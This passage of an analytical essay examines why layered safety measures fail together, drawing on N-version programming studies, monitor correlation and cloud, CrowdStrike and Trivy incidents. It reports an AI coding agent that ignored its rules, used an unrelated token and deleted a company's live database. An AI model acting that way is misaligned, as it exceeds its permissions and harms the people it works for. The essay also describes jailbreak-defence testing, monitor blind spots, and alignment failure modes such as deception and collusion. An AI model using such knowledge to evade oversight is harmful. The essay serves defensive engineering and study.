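The critics mainly complained that the students had worked without a rigorous development method. UCLA's own experiments had used a stricter one and had rarely found identical faults. Knight and Leveson replied that UCLA had never tested for independence, and that identical faults were the wrong thing to count because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. They also pointed to a later NASA study of twenty programs from four universities, whose team included one of the critics and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed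 independently.

The critics also considered 200 acceptance tests far too few for software that lives might depend on. The experimenters replied that these tests only decided which programs entered the experiment, after the students had done their own testing. More testing might not have helped much. In a separate study, Leveson and a colleague had found that extensive testing tended to miss the faults that made programs fail together, perhaps because testers overlook the same cases as programmers.

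The argument about scale is harder to settle. Knight and Leveson's specification was six pages long and their shortest program had about 300 lines, while UCLA's later experiment had a 64-page specification and a program of more than 1,200 lines. Knight and Leveson answered that both experiments were tiny by industrial standards, and that UCLA's specification was longer because it prescribed algorithms, which left the programs less room to differ. That is a fair answer to UCLA, but it doesn't show that large systems behave like small ones, and Knight and Leveson had said in the original paper that their result might not extend to other programs.

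Neither side disputed that voting can help. According to a table in the reply, a single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average, and a majority vote among three programs failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about 1. An engineer who assumed independence would have been right to add the other two programs but would have underestimated the remaining risk by a factor of about 40.

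Testing also cannot establish independence when the required reliability is very high. U.S. aviation rules effectively allow a critical system one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that no experiment can justify assuming independence at such reliability levels, and that the other arguments for it are too weak to treat it as an axiom.

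### How shared difficulty links separate layers

A model that Eckhardt and Lee published in 1985 explains how programmers who never meet can still fail together. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies it to AI systems that write, defend and test software. Let b(x) be the chance that the builder introduces a flaw in situation x, and t(x) the chance that the tester misses it. The chance that a flaw gets past both is

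average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t.

The covariance is positive when the same situations are hard for both layers. For example, two safety layers might each miss 1 in 1,000 easy cases and 1 in 10 hard ones, with a tenth of all cases being hard. Each layer then misses about 1.1% of cases overall. If their failures were independent, both would miss the same case about 1.2 times in 10,000. They actually do so about 10 times in 10,000, more than eight times as often, even though neither layer influences the other.

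Ghanem argues that sharing a model strengthens this effect, because a model tends to accept the same patterns it tends to produce. Under the usual standard for independent verification, the verifier must be technically, managerially and financially separate from the developer. Two companies can meet all three conditions while licensing the same model, and they will then have the same blind spots.

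### Programs written by AI agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the original experiment forty years later, with AI agents in place of the students. It used the original specification, five coding agents, 23 underlying models and three programming languages, which gave 69 combinations. Forty-eight programs passed the 200 entry tests and were then run on the million inputs. The table gives counts per million inputs. The predictions for a vote are calculated from the failure counts of the individual programs.

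| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Prediction under independence | about 126 | about 115 |
| Average failures of one program | about 700 | 387 |
| Average failures of a vote among three | about 40 | 131 |
| Prediction under independence | about 1 | about 0.3 |

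The vote cut failures about seventeenfold for the students' programs but only threefold for the AI agents'. The AI programs look more independent when measured by the number of inputs with simultaneous failures (3.7 times the prediction, against 10 times for the students'). But the vote is more revealing, because this count treats an input the same whether two programs fail on it or fifteen. Of the 210 pairs among the 21 AI programs that failed at all, 121 failed on exactly the same inputs, and 87 of those 121 paired programs from different agents.

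Most of these failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the conditions depend on the smallest circle that covers three points. Many programs instead calculated the circle through all three, which can be much larger when the points are nearly in a line. Two other conditions were ambiguous about how to measure an angle, so the specification was a shared source of error.

No failures occurred in 68% of the possible trios, and Ron and colleagues see the results as evidence for voting. That conclusion is reasonable for someone who wants better software cheaply. But none of the programs from OpenAI's Codex that passed the entry tests failed, so a buyer who chose Codex would not have needed voting. The experiment also covers only one specification, with one program per combination, and a rerun would change the exact counts.

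A broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern across 224 programming problems, twelve models and five languages. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, that share fell below 30%. Changing the model mattered much more than changing the programming language or the wording of the request.

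Buying the second model from another company helps, but less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the wrong answers of several hundred models. Two models agree on wrong answers more often if they have the same developer or architecture, and also if both are accurate. If that pattern holds, replacing two mediocre monitors with two excellent ones would reduce total misses but increase the share that both monitors have in common.

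Some of the evidence that different companies' models make the same errors is weaker than it looks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. But when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, so even perfect forecasters would have correlated errors. Questions with a known answer avoid this problem. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), all four models tested got 6 of 46 difficult science questions wrong, but the sample is too small to show much about how often different companies' models share mistakes.

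### Seven defences around one model

Programs that compute the same function are only a rough stand-in for safety layers, which usually work in different ways. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (August 2026), Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven defences against jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give answers its developers trained it to refuse. They tested the defences on two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2 7B, with 100 harmful requests. They used an automated attack that adapted to each defence, and ran it three times. The table shows how often Vicuna gave a harmful answer under this attack and a second type that made far fewer attempts.

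| Defence | How it works | First attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 22% |
| Likelihood filter | Rejects text that the model finds improbable | 72% | 24% |
| Anomaly statistic | Looks for odd-looking text without using a model | 74% | 24% |
| Early probe | Reads the model's internal activity at an early stage | 75% | 21% |
| Middle probe | Reads the same activity halfway through | 73% | 21% |
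| Refusal prompt | Gives the model standing instructions that encourage refusal | 75% | 7% |
| Altered copies | Sends several altered copies of the request and takes a vote | 65% | 19% |
| Guard model | Uses a separate model to classify requests and answers | 3% | 19% |

For every pair of defences, Alotaibi and Ahmed calculated the correlation between the lists of requests that got through. A value of 1 would mean identical lists. Some requests succeed more easily than others whatever the defence, so they also attacked the unprotected model repeatedly and compared those lists with each other, which gave a baseline correlation of 0.62. The correlations for the fifteen pairs that did not include the guard model ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, and none exceeded the baseline by more than the measurement error.

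They then measured each request's difficulty by its success rate against the unprotected model. On Vicuna, difficulty explained 71% of the association among those fifteen pairs. It explained 34% on Llama 2 and 48% under the second type of attack, so the 71% figure doesn't hold generally.

Alotaibi and Ahmed do not conclude that the shared model caused the association, though they had expected it to, since all seven defences surround the model and several depend directly on its output or internal state. Most of the association disappears once they account for difficulty, and the rest is no larger than the agreement between two attacks on a model with no defence. The choice of requests or the automatic grader could also have contributed. Testing whether the shared model is a cause would require changing the model while keeping the defences fixed. The question remains open, so the study is not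 evidence that sharing a model is harmless.

When the researchers gave all seven defences the same 800 attack prompts, four let through at least 96%. A correlation between two filters that rarely block anything mostly reflects the behaviour of the model behind them. The guard model was much stronger, but its failure rate rose from 3% to 19% under the second attack, even though that attack made only about a thirtieth as many attempts. An estimate of independence based on one attacker may not hold for another.

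They also attacked six defences together, leaving out the guard model. Based on the separate tests, 47% of requests should have got past all six, but 57% did. That was still better than the 65% that got past the strongest of the six alone. Adding the guard model reduced the figure to 2%, about the same as with the guard model alone. But the full set refused 83 of 100 harmless requests, including 23 that no single defence had refused. Two defences, the refusal prompt and the altered copies, change what the model receives, and in the full set they led to refusals that neither had caused alone. Testing the defences separately therefore underestimated both the refusals of harmless requests and the successful attacks on the six. The models were small and old, so the result may not carry over to the strongest current ones.

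### Seven alignment techniques

Developers also combine techniques for training a model to behave safely. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare seven of them against seven conditions under which they might fail:

- safety costs more than developers will pay;
- AI capabilities advance very far or very suddenly;
- a model learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' aims;
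- AI systems collude with each other;
- training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, produces broad misbehaviour;
- checking a result is about as hard as producing it;
- lessons from safety training carry over to new situations in dangerous ways.

Three of the techniques fit easily into current practice: training on people's ratings of a model's answers, training on another AI's ratings, and having a weaker model supervise a stronger one. In the comparison, the last two are vulnerable to the same six conditions. Training on people's ratings is vulnerable to all of these except collusion, which requires a second AI. Dung and Mai attribute most of the overlap to the training process all three share.

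Two other techniques, debate and representation engineering, complement each other better because both fail under only one condition, dangerous carry-over from training. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge. In representation engineering, developers adjust a model's internal activity directly. The remaining two techniques avoid many of the conditions but cost more. One is a system designed to explain and predict without pursuing goals, and the other is a method in which a person divides hard tasks among weaker AIs.

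Dung and Mai base this comparison on argument rather than measurement, and they call it exploratory. In their table, they mark dividing tasks among weaker AIs as not prone to deception or collusion, but in the text they write that it may be prone to both. The comparison is useful as a list of questions to ask about a proposed combination, but its ticks and crosses should not be read as probabilities.

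### A shared model as a dependency

Separate accounts do not make two layers independent if both use the same model, specification or training data. The invented retailer's output filter and action monitor use the same language model. If the retailer runs a second copy in the monitor's own account, an outage of the first copy no longer stops both layers. But both copies are still the same model, so a fraudulent request that one fails to detect will probably get past the other too.

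Using different models for the two layers would not fix a gap in the specification. If the refund policy doesn't cover refunds to a card other than the one used to pay, both layers may approve such a refund while following the policy. Shared training data is harder to detect, because competing companies train their models on much of the same public text.

Ghanem proposes testing the monitor on a mix of bad actions, some by the agent it watches and some from other sources, and comparing how often it misses each kind. If it misses 20% of the agent's and 10% of the others, the two fail together twice as often as they would if their failures were independent. The retailer would have to repeat the test whenever either model changes. It can also rely more on checks that involve no language model, such as its daily refund limit. Persuasive wording can't change the running total of refunds, but a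 fraud that stays below the limit still gets through.

Conversely, using different models for two safety layers does not help if one login can disable both. None of these studies measured that kind of failure. The researchers kept the equipment running and counted wrong answers or successful attacks. Ron and colleagues state that they did not test network outages or crashes of external tools. A low correlation between two monitors' mistakes is therefore not evidence of what happens when someone deletes the account that contains them.

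Dependencies of this kind are easier to demonstrate than common blind spots because the test doesn't require a million inputs. An organisation can suspend one account or revoke one login during a drill and see which layers stop. A single trial can prove that two layers share a dependency, but if both keep running, they may still share one that nobody thought to test.

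## Separate cloud accounts: Code Spaces, UniSuper and PocketOS

A backup is a safety layer because it limits the harm from a deletion, but it works only if whatever deleted the original can't also delete the copy. Three companies found out which of their backups met this condition when something deleted their live systems in the cloud. Code Spaces lost its backups and closed down. UniSuper's backups survived. PocketOS spent a weekend believing it had lost three months of data, until its hosting company produced a copy.

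### Code Spaces

Code Spaces stored other companies' source code on computers it rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS). On 17 June 2014 attackers flooded its servers with traffic, a kind of attack it faced often and could usually handle. This time someone had also entered the web console the company used to manage its AWS account and left messages there that led to a demand for a large fee. The blogger Dissent (2014) reproduced the company's closing notice, which describes the next twelve hours, in *Code Spaces destroyed in wake of extortion demand*.

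The intruder never got inside the machines to read their contents, because that required private keys kept elsewhere, but anyone with console access could delete a whole machine without those keys. Staff changed the console passwords, but the intruder had already created spare logins and started deleting things on noticing the attempt. By the time staff regained control, the intruder had deleted every disk snapshot, storage bucket (a container for files) and saved machine image, along with some of the live disks and machines.

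All the customers' Git repositories and some of those in Subversion, an older system, could still be exported, but the intruder had deleted every backup of them, including what the company called its "offsite backups". Network Computing's *Code Spaces* argues that copies in several of Amazon's regions don't count as offsite if one console controls them all. It suggests giving only one login the right to delete backups and keeping that login's key fob in the office safe.

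The company did not explain in its notice how the intruder got the first login. A stronger login might have prevented the break-in, and a second AWS account with its own logins would have preserved the backups even after it. It is less certain that the company would have survived. It blamed the cost of the incident, the expected refunds and the damage to its credibility, and a good backup only partly helps with those.

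### UniSuper

UniSuper is an Australian retirement fund with about 615,000 members. It used Google Cloud VMware Engine, a service in which Google runs a "private cloud", a group of machines reserved for one customer. In early 2023, Google's staff set up one of UniSuper's private clouds with an internal tool and left one field blank. Nobody knew that the blank field defaulted to a fixed term of one year, and the system deleted the private cloud when the year ended. Google warns customers before deletions they request, but UniSuper had not requested this one, so it got no warning.

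Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) reports that the deletion did not touch UniSuper's backups in Google Cloud Storage in the same region, and that these were "instrumental" in the recovery, together with third-party backup software. This contradicts many accounts of the incident, which credit a copy held by another company. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024), for instance, claims that the fund would have lost everything it stored with Google without a third-party backup. The use of third-party software does not show that copies were held outside Google, since such software can write them to Google's storage.

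UniSuper probably had copies both in Google Cloud and with another provider. iTnews' *UniSuper private cloud, secondary systems taken out by "rare" Google Cloud "issues"* (2024) reports that the fund also used other cloud providers and suggested it could rely on them for some records. UniSuper (2024) now refers readers of its first joint statement with Google to Google's later explanation, which it calls a clarification. On that evidence, the outside copy was a useful safeguard but not the only copy left.

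Google doesn't explain why the backups in its storage service survived, but its list of what the deletion didn't affect makes the reason fairly clear. The one-year term belonged to a single private cloud. The storage service, UniSuper's other private clouds and its Google account were separate objects without that term. The deleted private cloud spanned two zones, which are separate sites within a region, but this gave no protection because the deletion applied to all of it.

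A boundary between two services was enough for UniSuper because the fault affected only one of them. But an intruder with the same access as the Code Spaces intruder could have deleted both the private cloud and the stored backups from the same console.

Even with intact backups, recovery took several days of round-the-clock work by both companies. They had to rebuild the private cloud, its network and security settings, and the applications before they could use the data. UniSuper had restored all its services by 15 May, according to IT Brew (2024).

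### PocketOS

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. It ran on Railway, a hosting company. On Friday, 24 April 2026, the AI coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. When a login failed to match, the agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which is a virtual disk.

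To do this, the agent needed a token, a string of characters that lets a program give commands to Railway. It found one in an unrelated file. The company's founder, Crane, explains in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that staff had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know it could also delete volumes. The agent's single command took nine seconds to delete the volume, which held the live customer database.

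Cursor's standing instructions and PocketOS's own project rules both told the agent not to run destructive commands. Both safeguards relied on the same model following written instructions, so one lapse defeated both. Crane concludes that the limits have to be in the token system and the hosting company's software, where a model cannot ignore them. He also quotes the agent's written "confession", which lists the rules it broke. The list is accurate enough, but a model's explanation of its own earlier action is weak evidence of what caused it.

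Railway kept a volume's ordinary backups inside the volume itself, and its documentation warned that wiping the volume would delete them. PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day reconstructing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway had another copy of the data. Its employee Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that the company keeps offsite "disaster backups" for every customer, even those who haven't set up backups. The agent's command had made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen, but Railway recovered all the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that both sides told ABC News the recovery took 30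 minutes once Crane and Railway's chief executive were in contact. By then more than 30 hours had passed since the deletion. The agent couldn't reach the offsite copy, but neither could Crane, who didn't know it existed.

A customer can't safely rely on a backup like that. Less than two weeks earlier, in Railway's support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee had told another customer that the same command deleted a volume immediately and permanently. The 48-hour grace period in Railway's documentation covered only deletions that a person made through the website.

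Crane writes that every Railway token has full powers. Railway's Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but admits that the website made the most powerful kind the easiest to create. A token limited to the staging environment would probably have prevented the loss. Crane is still partly right, because those limits restrict where a token works but not which commands it allows. A week after the incident, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that the 48-hour grace period now also covers deletions made by programs. That would have let PocketOS recover its data if somebody had noticed the deletion within two days.

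| | Code Spaces, 2014 | UniSuper, 2024 | PocketOS, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What deleted the live system | An intruder in the AWS console | A one-year term set by a blank field | An AI agent with an overpowered token |
| Backups it also reached | Snapshots and "offsite" copies in the same AWS account | None reported | Backups inside the deleted volume |
| Backups it could not reach | None reported | Copies in a separate Google storage service, and probably copies elsewhere | Railway's own offsite copies |
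| Result | The company closed | All services back by 15 May after days of work | All data back after about two days |

A copy survived if the login or fault that caused the deletion could not delete it too. The number of copies and the distance between them made little difference. Keeping a copy in a separate account is the usual way to protect it without knowing in advance which login or fault will cause a deletion.

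### How an account boundary works

AWS documents its account system in detail, and the other large providers have close equivalents. The invented retailer, for example, runs its refund agent in one account and is about to move its audit log to a second.

Every command to a cloud provider comes from an identity, either a person or a program, that belongs to an account. AWS (2025) describes the account as an isolation boundary that allows no outside access by default. An administrator with every permission in the agent's account can delete everything there but, by default, has no permissions in the log's account. According to the blog cloudonaut, a company that keeps its test and live systems in one account needs rules for machines, storage, databases and network traffic to separate them, while two accounts provide the same isolation from the start.

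The retailer then has to give the agent's account enough access to deliver records to the log. One common way is a role, a set of permissions that an identity from another account can take on for a limited time. The log's administrators decide who may use the role and what it allows. Here it only needs to allow adding new records. If it also allows managing the storage, an intruder in the agent's account can delete the log, so the retailer benefits very little from keeping the log in a separate account.

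Many companies set up their accounts with AWS Control Tower, which creates a powerful role in the accounts it manages. Control Tower also blocks changes to the access rules of the log storage, but a guide on AWS re:Post, the provider's help site, notes that administrators can get around the block by using that role. The guide advises against this, but anyone who can take on the role can still do it, so any survey of shared dependencies should list who has that access.

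A company with several accounts usually groups them into an organisation, with a management account at the top. From the management account, the company can set service control policies, which limit what anyone in the other accounts can do. According to AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)*, these policies never grant permissions. A command goes through only if the account's own permissions and every policy above the account allow it. The limits apply even to an account's root user, the original login, which otherwise has unlimited power. One policy that AWS applies to accounts in a new, simplified service prevents their users from closing the account. Without such a rule, an intruder who couldn't delete the records one by one might instead close the account that held them.

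For logs, AWS recommends a separate account used only to store security records and backups, with tightly controlled access. Akamai's *Protect logs in Object Storage* likewise recommends admitting only security administrators to the log account, because anyone who can delete the storage, manage its keys or change its permissions can interfere with the records. The retailer's production administrators would then be unable to alter old entries. They could still send false entries or stop the agent's account from sending new ones, so the log also needs an alarm for when records stop arriving.

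Write-once storage protects the records from the log's own administrators. AWS offers it in two modes. In governance mode, users with a special permission can delete a record before its retention period ends. In compliance mode nobody can, including the root user, and according to a guide on AWS Community, the only way to remove the records early is to delete the whole account. The rule against closing accounts therefore helps protect the records too. But service control policies don't bind the management account, which can close the other accounts, so the log's protection ultimately depends on who can log in to the management account.

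AWS also sells a combined product for backups. AWS's *Logically air-gapped vault* describes storage that is locked in compliance mode and, by default, encrypted with a key that AWS holds. If the customer kept the key in the production account, an intruder could make the backups unreadable by destroying it. Despite the name, the vault is still on AWS's own systems, and the gap consists of permissions.

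An intruder who takes over the backup account or the management account can't delete the copies in a locked vault, but AWS acknowledges that the owner loses access to them. Previously, the owner had to ask AWS support to restore access. With multi-party approval, a team of trusted people chosen in advance can jointly give a new recovery account access to the vault. AWS says this account can be outside the organisation.

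This approval is for recovering backups, since compliance mode already prevents anyone from deleting them early. In Microsoft's Azure Backup, a backup administrator who wants to turn off certain protections against deletion first needs permission from whoever controls a separate "resource guard", which can be in another subscription. This method suits backups that staff sometimes have good reason to delete early, but its protection depends on the second person actually reviewing each request.

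### What separate accounts still share

The management account is the most obvious shared dependency. If the retailer's two accounts belong to one organisation, an intruder in the management account can close both, loosen their rules, or use a ready-made role to enter them. The retailer should therefore run nothing else in the management account and give very few people a login.

Mistakes at that level also affect everything below. Each organisation starts with a default policy that allows all actions. If an administrator removes it without replacing it, every command in every member account fails. If an administrator turns the policies off, AWS detaches all of them and does not reattach them when someone turns them back on. AWS strongly recommends trying a new policy on one or a few accounts first. An organisation-wide rule is a safeguard but also a possible common cause of failure, because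 a careless one could stop the retailer's agent, monitor and log at the same time.

Separate accounts often share an identity provider too, and even multi-party approval can depend on it. AWS re:Post's *How do I create a logically air-gapped vault in AWS Backup* begins its setup instructions with the company's AWS identity service, where approvers get their logins. Someone who controls that service might be able to approve requests in several people's names.

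The accounts also share a provider and usually a bill, which the management account pays for the whole organisation. The provider can suspend a customer even if nobody has broken in and the customer hasn't run a mistaken command. This happened to Railway less than a month after it recovered PocketOS's database.

On 19 May 2026 an automated process at Google wrongly suspended the account that ran Railway's central systems. Railway also ran customers' programs on AWS and on its own hardware, and those programs kept running. But *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026) explains that the servers directing visitors to them got their routes from a system in the suspended account. When the servers' stored copy of the routes expired, every program on Railway became unreachable, wherever it ran. Railway had built the routing system to survive the loss of several machines and had tested this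 on live traffic, but all those machines were in the suspended account.

Google restored the account within minutes, but this did not restore the disks, machines and network, and the disruption lasted about eight hours. InfoQ (2026) reports that Google gave no public explanation, and quotes a Railway customer who made an emergency move to Microsoft's Azure. Railway is now spreading its databases across AWS and its own hardware, and plans to keep Google only as a backup.

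Railway's engineers write that the same automated action affected many Google Cloud accounts. A company with its safety layers in two accounts at one provider might lose both to such an action, even if the accounts are billed separately. A copy in another Google service saved UniSuper when its private cloud was deleted, but such a copy is no use while the whole account is suspended.

Only a copy with another provider protects against this, but few organisations need to duplicate everything there. The retailer could keep a daily copy of its audit log with a second provider, under a login that the first provider's identity service doesn't control. Its agent would still stop whenever the first provider did, which would be fine for refunds. A hospital or a bank might need the service to continue, which means running it in two places and removing hidden dependencies like Railway's routes.

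### What separation costs

Separate accounts cost nothing extra, since AWS charges only for what customers use. AWS also doesn't charge for using multi-party approval with its vaults, beyond storage and data transfer. If storage costs two cents per gigabyte a month, a second copy of five terabytes costs about $100 a month. Having an engineer spend a day each quarter testing that copy would probably cost more.

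Most of the expense is labour. Each account needs its own logins, alarms, network settings and updates, and someone has to maintain the roles that connect it to the others. AWS recommends automating this, but the automation then needs permissions in every account and becomes another shared dependency. Published measurements of the staff time are hard to find, but it must vary widely, since AWS says an organisation may need anywhere from a few accounts to thousands.

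Protection also gets in the way of ordinary work. Suppose the retailer's security team buys a tool that needs to read the audit log. Control Tower blocks changes to the log's access rules, so a guide on AWS re:Post shows how to copy the records to storage the team controls. The team then pays for two copies of the records and has to protect any personal data in both. Mistakes are also hard to undo. If an administrator using compliance mode accidentally sets the retention period to ten years instead of one, the company can't shorten it and may have trouble complying with a customer's legal right to have data erased.

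These costs help explain why small companies put separation off. AWS tells customers who are only experimenting in a single account that they can ignore its advice on multiple accounts until they plan their first production systems. That is sensible, but an experiment can turn into a production system without anyone planning it, and moving a running system to a new account means rebuilding its permissions and connections. For production systems, AWS's *SEC01-BP01 Separate workloads using accounts* rates the risk of not separating them as high.

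A small company can get most of the benefit from one extra account that holds only logs and backups, with write-once storage and two or three logins that give access to nothing else. It should also practise restoring a copy into an empty account without using anything from the old one. If the PocketOS team had tried this, they would have learned before they needed the backups that these disappear with the volume. UniSuper's recovery suggests that the exercise should also cover network and security settings, because a company that has saved only its database may still need days to rebuild the rest of its systems.

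## Separate deployment pipelines: CrowdStrike and Trivy

Two safety layers in separate cloud accounts can still fail together if one deployment pipeline releases software to both. Pipelines also bring in software from outside suppliers, and security tools are a particular risk because they need broad access. In July 2024 an update to the security company CrowdStrike's software crashed more than 8 million Windows computers. In March 2026 intruders put malicious code into Trivy, a free scanner for known software vulnerabilities, and the damage spread to LiteLLM, a gateway that many companies use to reach AI models.

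### CrowdStrike's update of 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor monitors customers' computers for signs of an intrusion. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can observe nearly everything and start before most malicious software does. An error in the kernel stops the whole computer, including any other safety layer on it.

The company updates the sensor by releasing new versions of the program and, between versions, sending out files of patterns for the existing program to look for. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) stresses that these files are configuration data, not code.

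In February 2024, version 7.11 of the sensor added a way to detect attacks that misuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. A definitions file listed 21 fields for each pattern to match, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. For months this made no difference, because the 21st field of every pattern was a wildcard, which matches any value.

According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released a routine update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July. One of the update's two new patterns required a particular value in the 21st field. Windows crashed when the sensor tried to read that value, which didn't exist. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than 8 million Windows systems went into reboot loops. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* explains that machines running Linux or macOS kept working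 because they don't use the updated file.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but many of the crashing computers couldn't stay on long enough to receive the correction. Staff had to delete the file by hand, often one machine at a time. By 29 July about 99% of the usual number of Windows sensors were back online.

### Why the checker missed the mistake

Before each release, a program called the Content Validator checked the new patterns against the definitions file, which listed 21 fields, and passed them. CrowdStrike's engineers had written the patterns in an editing tool based on the same file. The validator found no mismatch because it and the patterns followed the same wrong specification, which nobody had compared with the sensor's code. The students and AI agents in the N-version experiments made some of their shared errors in the same way.

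The other tests also shared a blind spot. The automated tests of the new feature used twelve fixed cases, all with a wildcard in the 21st field, and the stress test used a pattern that matched any value. Microsoft's certification programme tested each version of the sensor with the pattern files current at the time, so it didn't cover a file written five months later. CrowdStrike writes that the mismatch got past "multiple layers of build validation and testing", but for this fault the layers were equivalent to a single test. Loading the new file on one ordinary Windows computer would probably have revealed the problem within minutes.

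CrowdStrike concluded in its analysis that each new pattern should go out in stages, but didn't explain why earlier ones had not. The likely reason is that the company designed these files to respond to new threats "at operational speed" and regarded them as data, which people tend to consider safer than code. Delay is harmful when an attack is already under way, but this update was meant to collect information about possible new techniques, so waiting a few hours would have done little harm.

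The company made several changes within weeks:

- since 27 July, its build tools have checked that the number of fields matches the number of values the sensor supplies;
- the sensor now checks that a value exists before reading it, a fix CrowdStrike also prepared for older versions back to 7.11;
- the tests put a real value in every field, and each new pattern goes through its own tests before release;
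- new patterns go to a small test group and then to successively larger groups of computers, with a wait at each step;
- customers can choose where and when they receive these files.

CrowdStrike also hired two outside companies to review the sensor's code. Staged release is the most general of these measures because it can limit the damage from an error nobody thought to test for.

### The compromise of Trivy

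Many companies run Trivy, Aqua Security's free scanner, automatically each time they build their software. Trivy only needs to read the software it checks, but a program in a pipeline can usually read anything else available to its step. That may include the keys to a company's cloud accounts and the credentials for publishing its releases.

The dates below come from Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) and LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026).

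| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late February | Intruders exploit a misconfiguration in Trivy's automation and take a privileged token |
| 1 March | Trivy's team discloses the theft and replaces its credentials, but misses some |
| 19 March | The intruders release a malicious Trivy version and redirect existing version labels to malicious code |
| 22 March | They get back in and publish two more malicious versions |
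| 24 March | Two malicious versions of LiteLLM appear |

Many customers received the malicious code without choosing to update anything. Pipelines commonly select a tool by its version tag, a label that the tool's owner can move from one piece of code to another. The intruders moved 76 of the 77 tags on the component that runs Trivy inside GitHub, which hosts the project's code. Pipelines that had used the same version for years then ran the malicious code. It collected the secrets it could reach and then let the normal scan run, so the results looked right.

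Aqua Security gives two explanations for why one tag escaped. One is that a GitHub feature that makes releases unchangeable protected it, and the other is that the tag already pointed to the code the intruders used as their starting point. The difference matters to anyone who relies on that feature, because GitHub also showed an "Immutable" badge beside the altered tags. Aqua Security advises requesting a tool by the fingerprint of its exact code, which changes whenever the code does.

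Nobody has published a reliable count of victims. Minimus' *Trivy v0.69.4 Software Supply Chain Attack* (2026) mentions a rough estimate of at least 1,000 business environments, but Minimus sells competing security products. In *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026), Docker warned everyone who had downloaded certain Trivy images from its library during a period of more than three days.

Aqua Security also sells a commercial product that includes Trivy, and says it has found no indication that the intruders affected that product. By its own account, the company builds the product outside GitHub, with separate code repositories, build machines, secrets and signing systems, and adds changes from the free version only after a delay and a security review. Either the separation or the delay alone could have kept the malicious version out. The separation didn't protect everything, because the intruders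 made some of Aqua's internal repositories public on 22 March.

### How the damage reached LiteLLM

LiteLLM passes requests from a company's programs to models from many suppliers. Companies also use it to filter requests, log them and track spending, so at some companies it runs several AI safety layers.

LiteLLM's pipeline used Trivy to scan its code, and LiteLLM believes the compromise started there. In its later account of the causes, the first one it listed was that all the pipeline's steps shared one environment. The scanner therefore ran alongside credentials it did not need. PyPI, the public library where Python programmers get their software, also traces the malicious releases to a token exposed through Trivy in its *Incident Report* (2026), and adds that intruders did the same to a package called telnyx. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* says that an outside researcher,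 Rami McCarthy, also connected LiteLLM's pipeline to the Trivy attack during the investigation.

The intruders could use the publishing credentials to upload their own versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, without changing its source code or using its pipeline. LiteLLM's official Docker image was unaffected because it pinned its components to specific versions.

LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, while Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) says about three hours. LiteLLM also tells anyone who installed the package without specifying an exact version during a window of more than five hours to check their systems, so it is safer to assume the longer exposure. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) reports more than 40,000 downloads,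 but the number of victims is probably smaller because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly.

### The rebuilt pipeline fails in October

LiteLLM released its next version on 30 March through a new pipeline. Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* describes isolated environments for scans and tests, a separate repository for releases, and publishing without long-lived credentials. An attacker who compromised the scanner would no longer find a token for uploading packages in the same environment.

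Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) acknowledge in *What we are changing after October 21* that the new pipeline itself built, signed and published a malicious version on 21 October 2026. The cause was a key that staff had accidentally made public in May. Jensen and Wang (2026) explain in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* that staff noticed the mistake and removed the file containing the key, but never cancelled the key. The key gave access to an experimental system for running AI agents, which held a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The intruder took that token on 10 October and used it to obtain tokens from two engineers.

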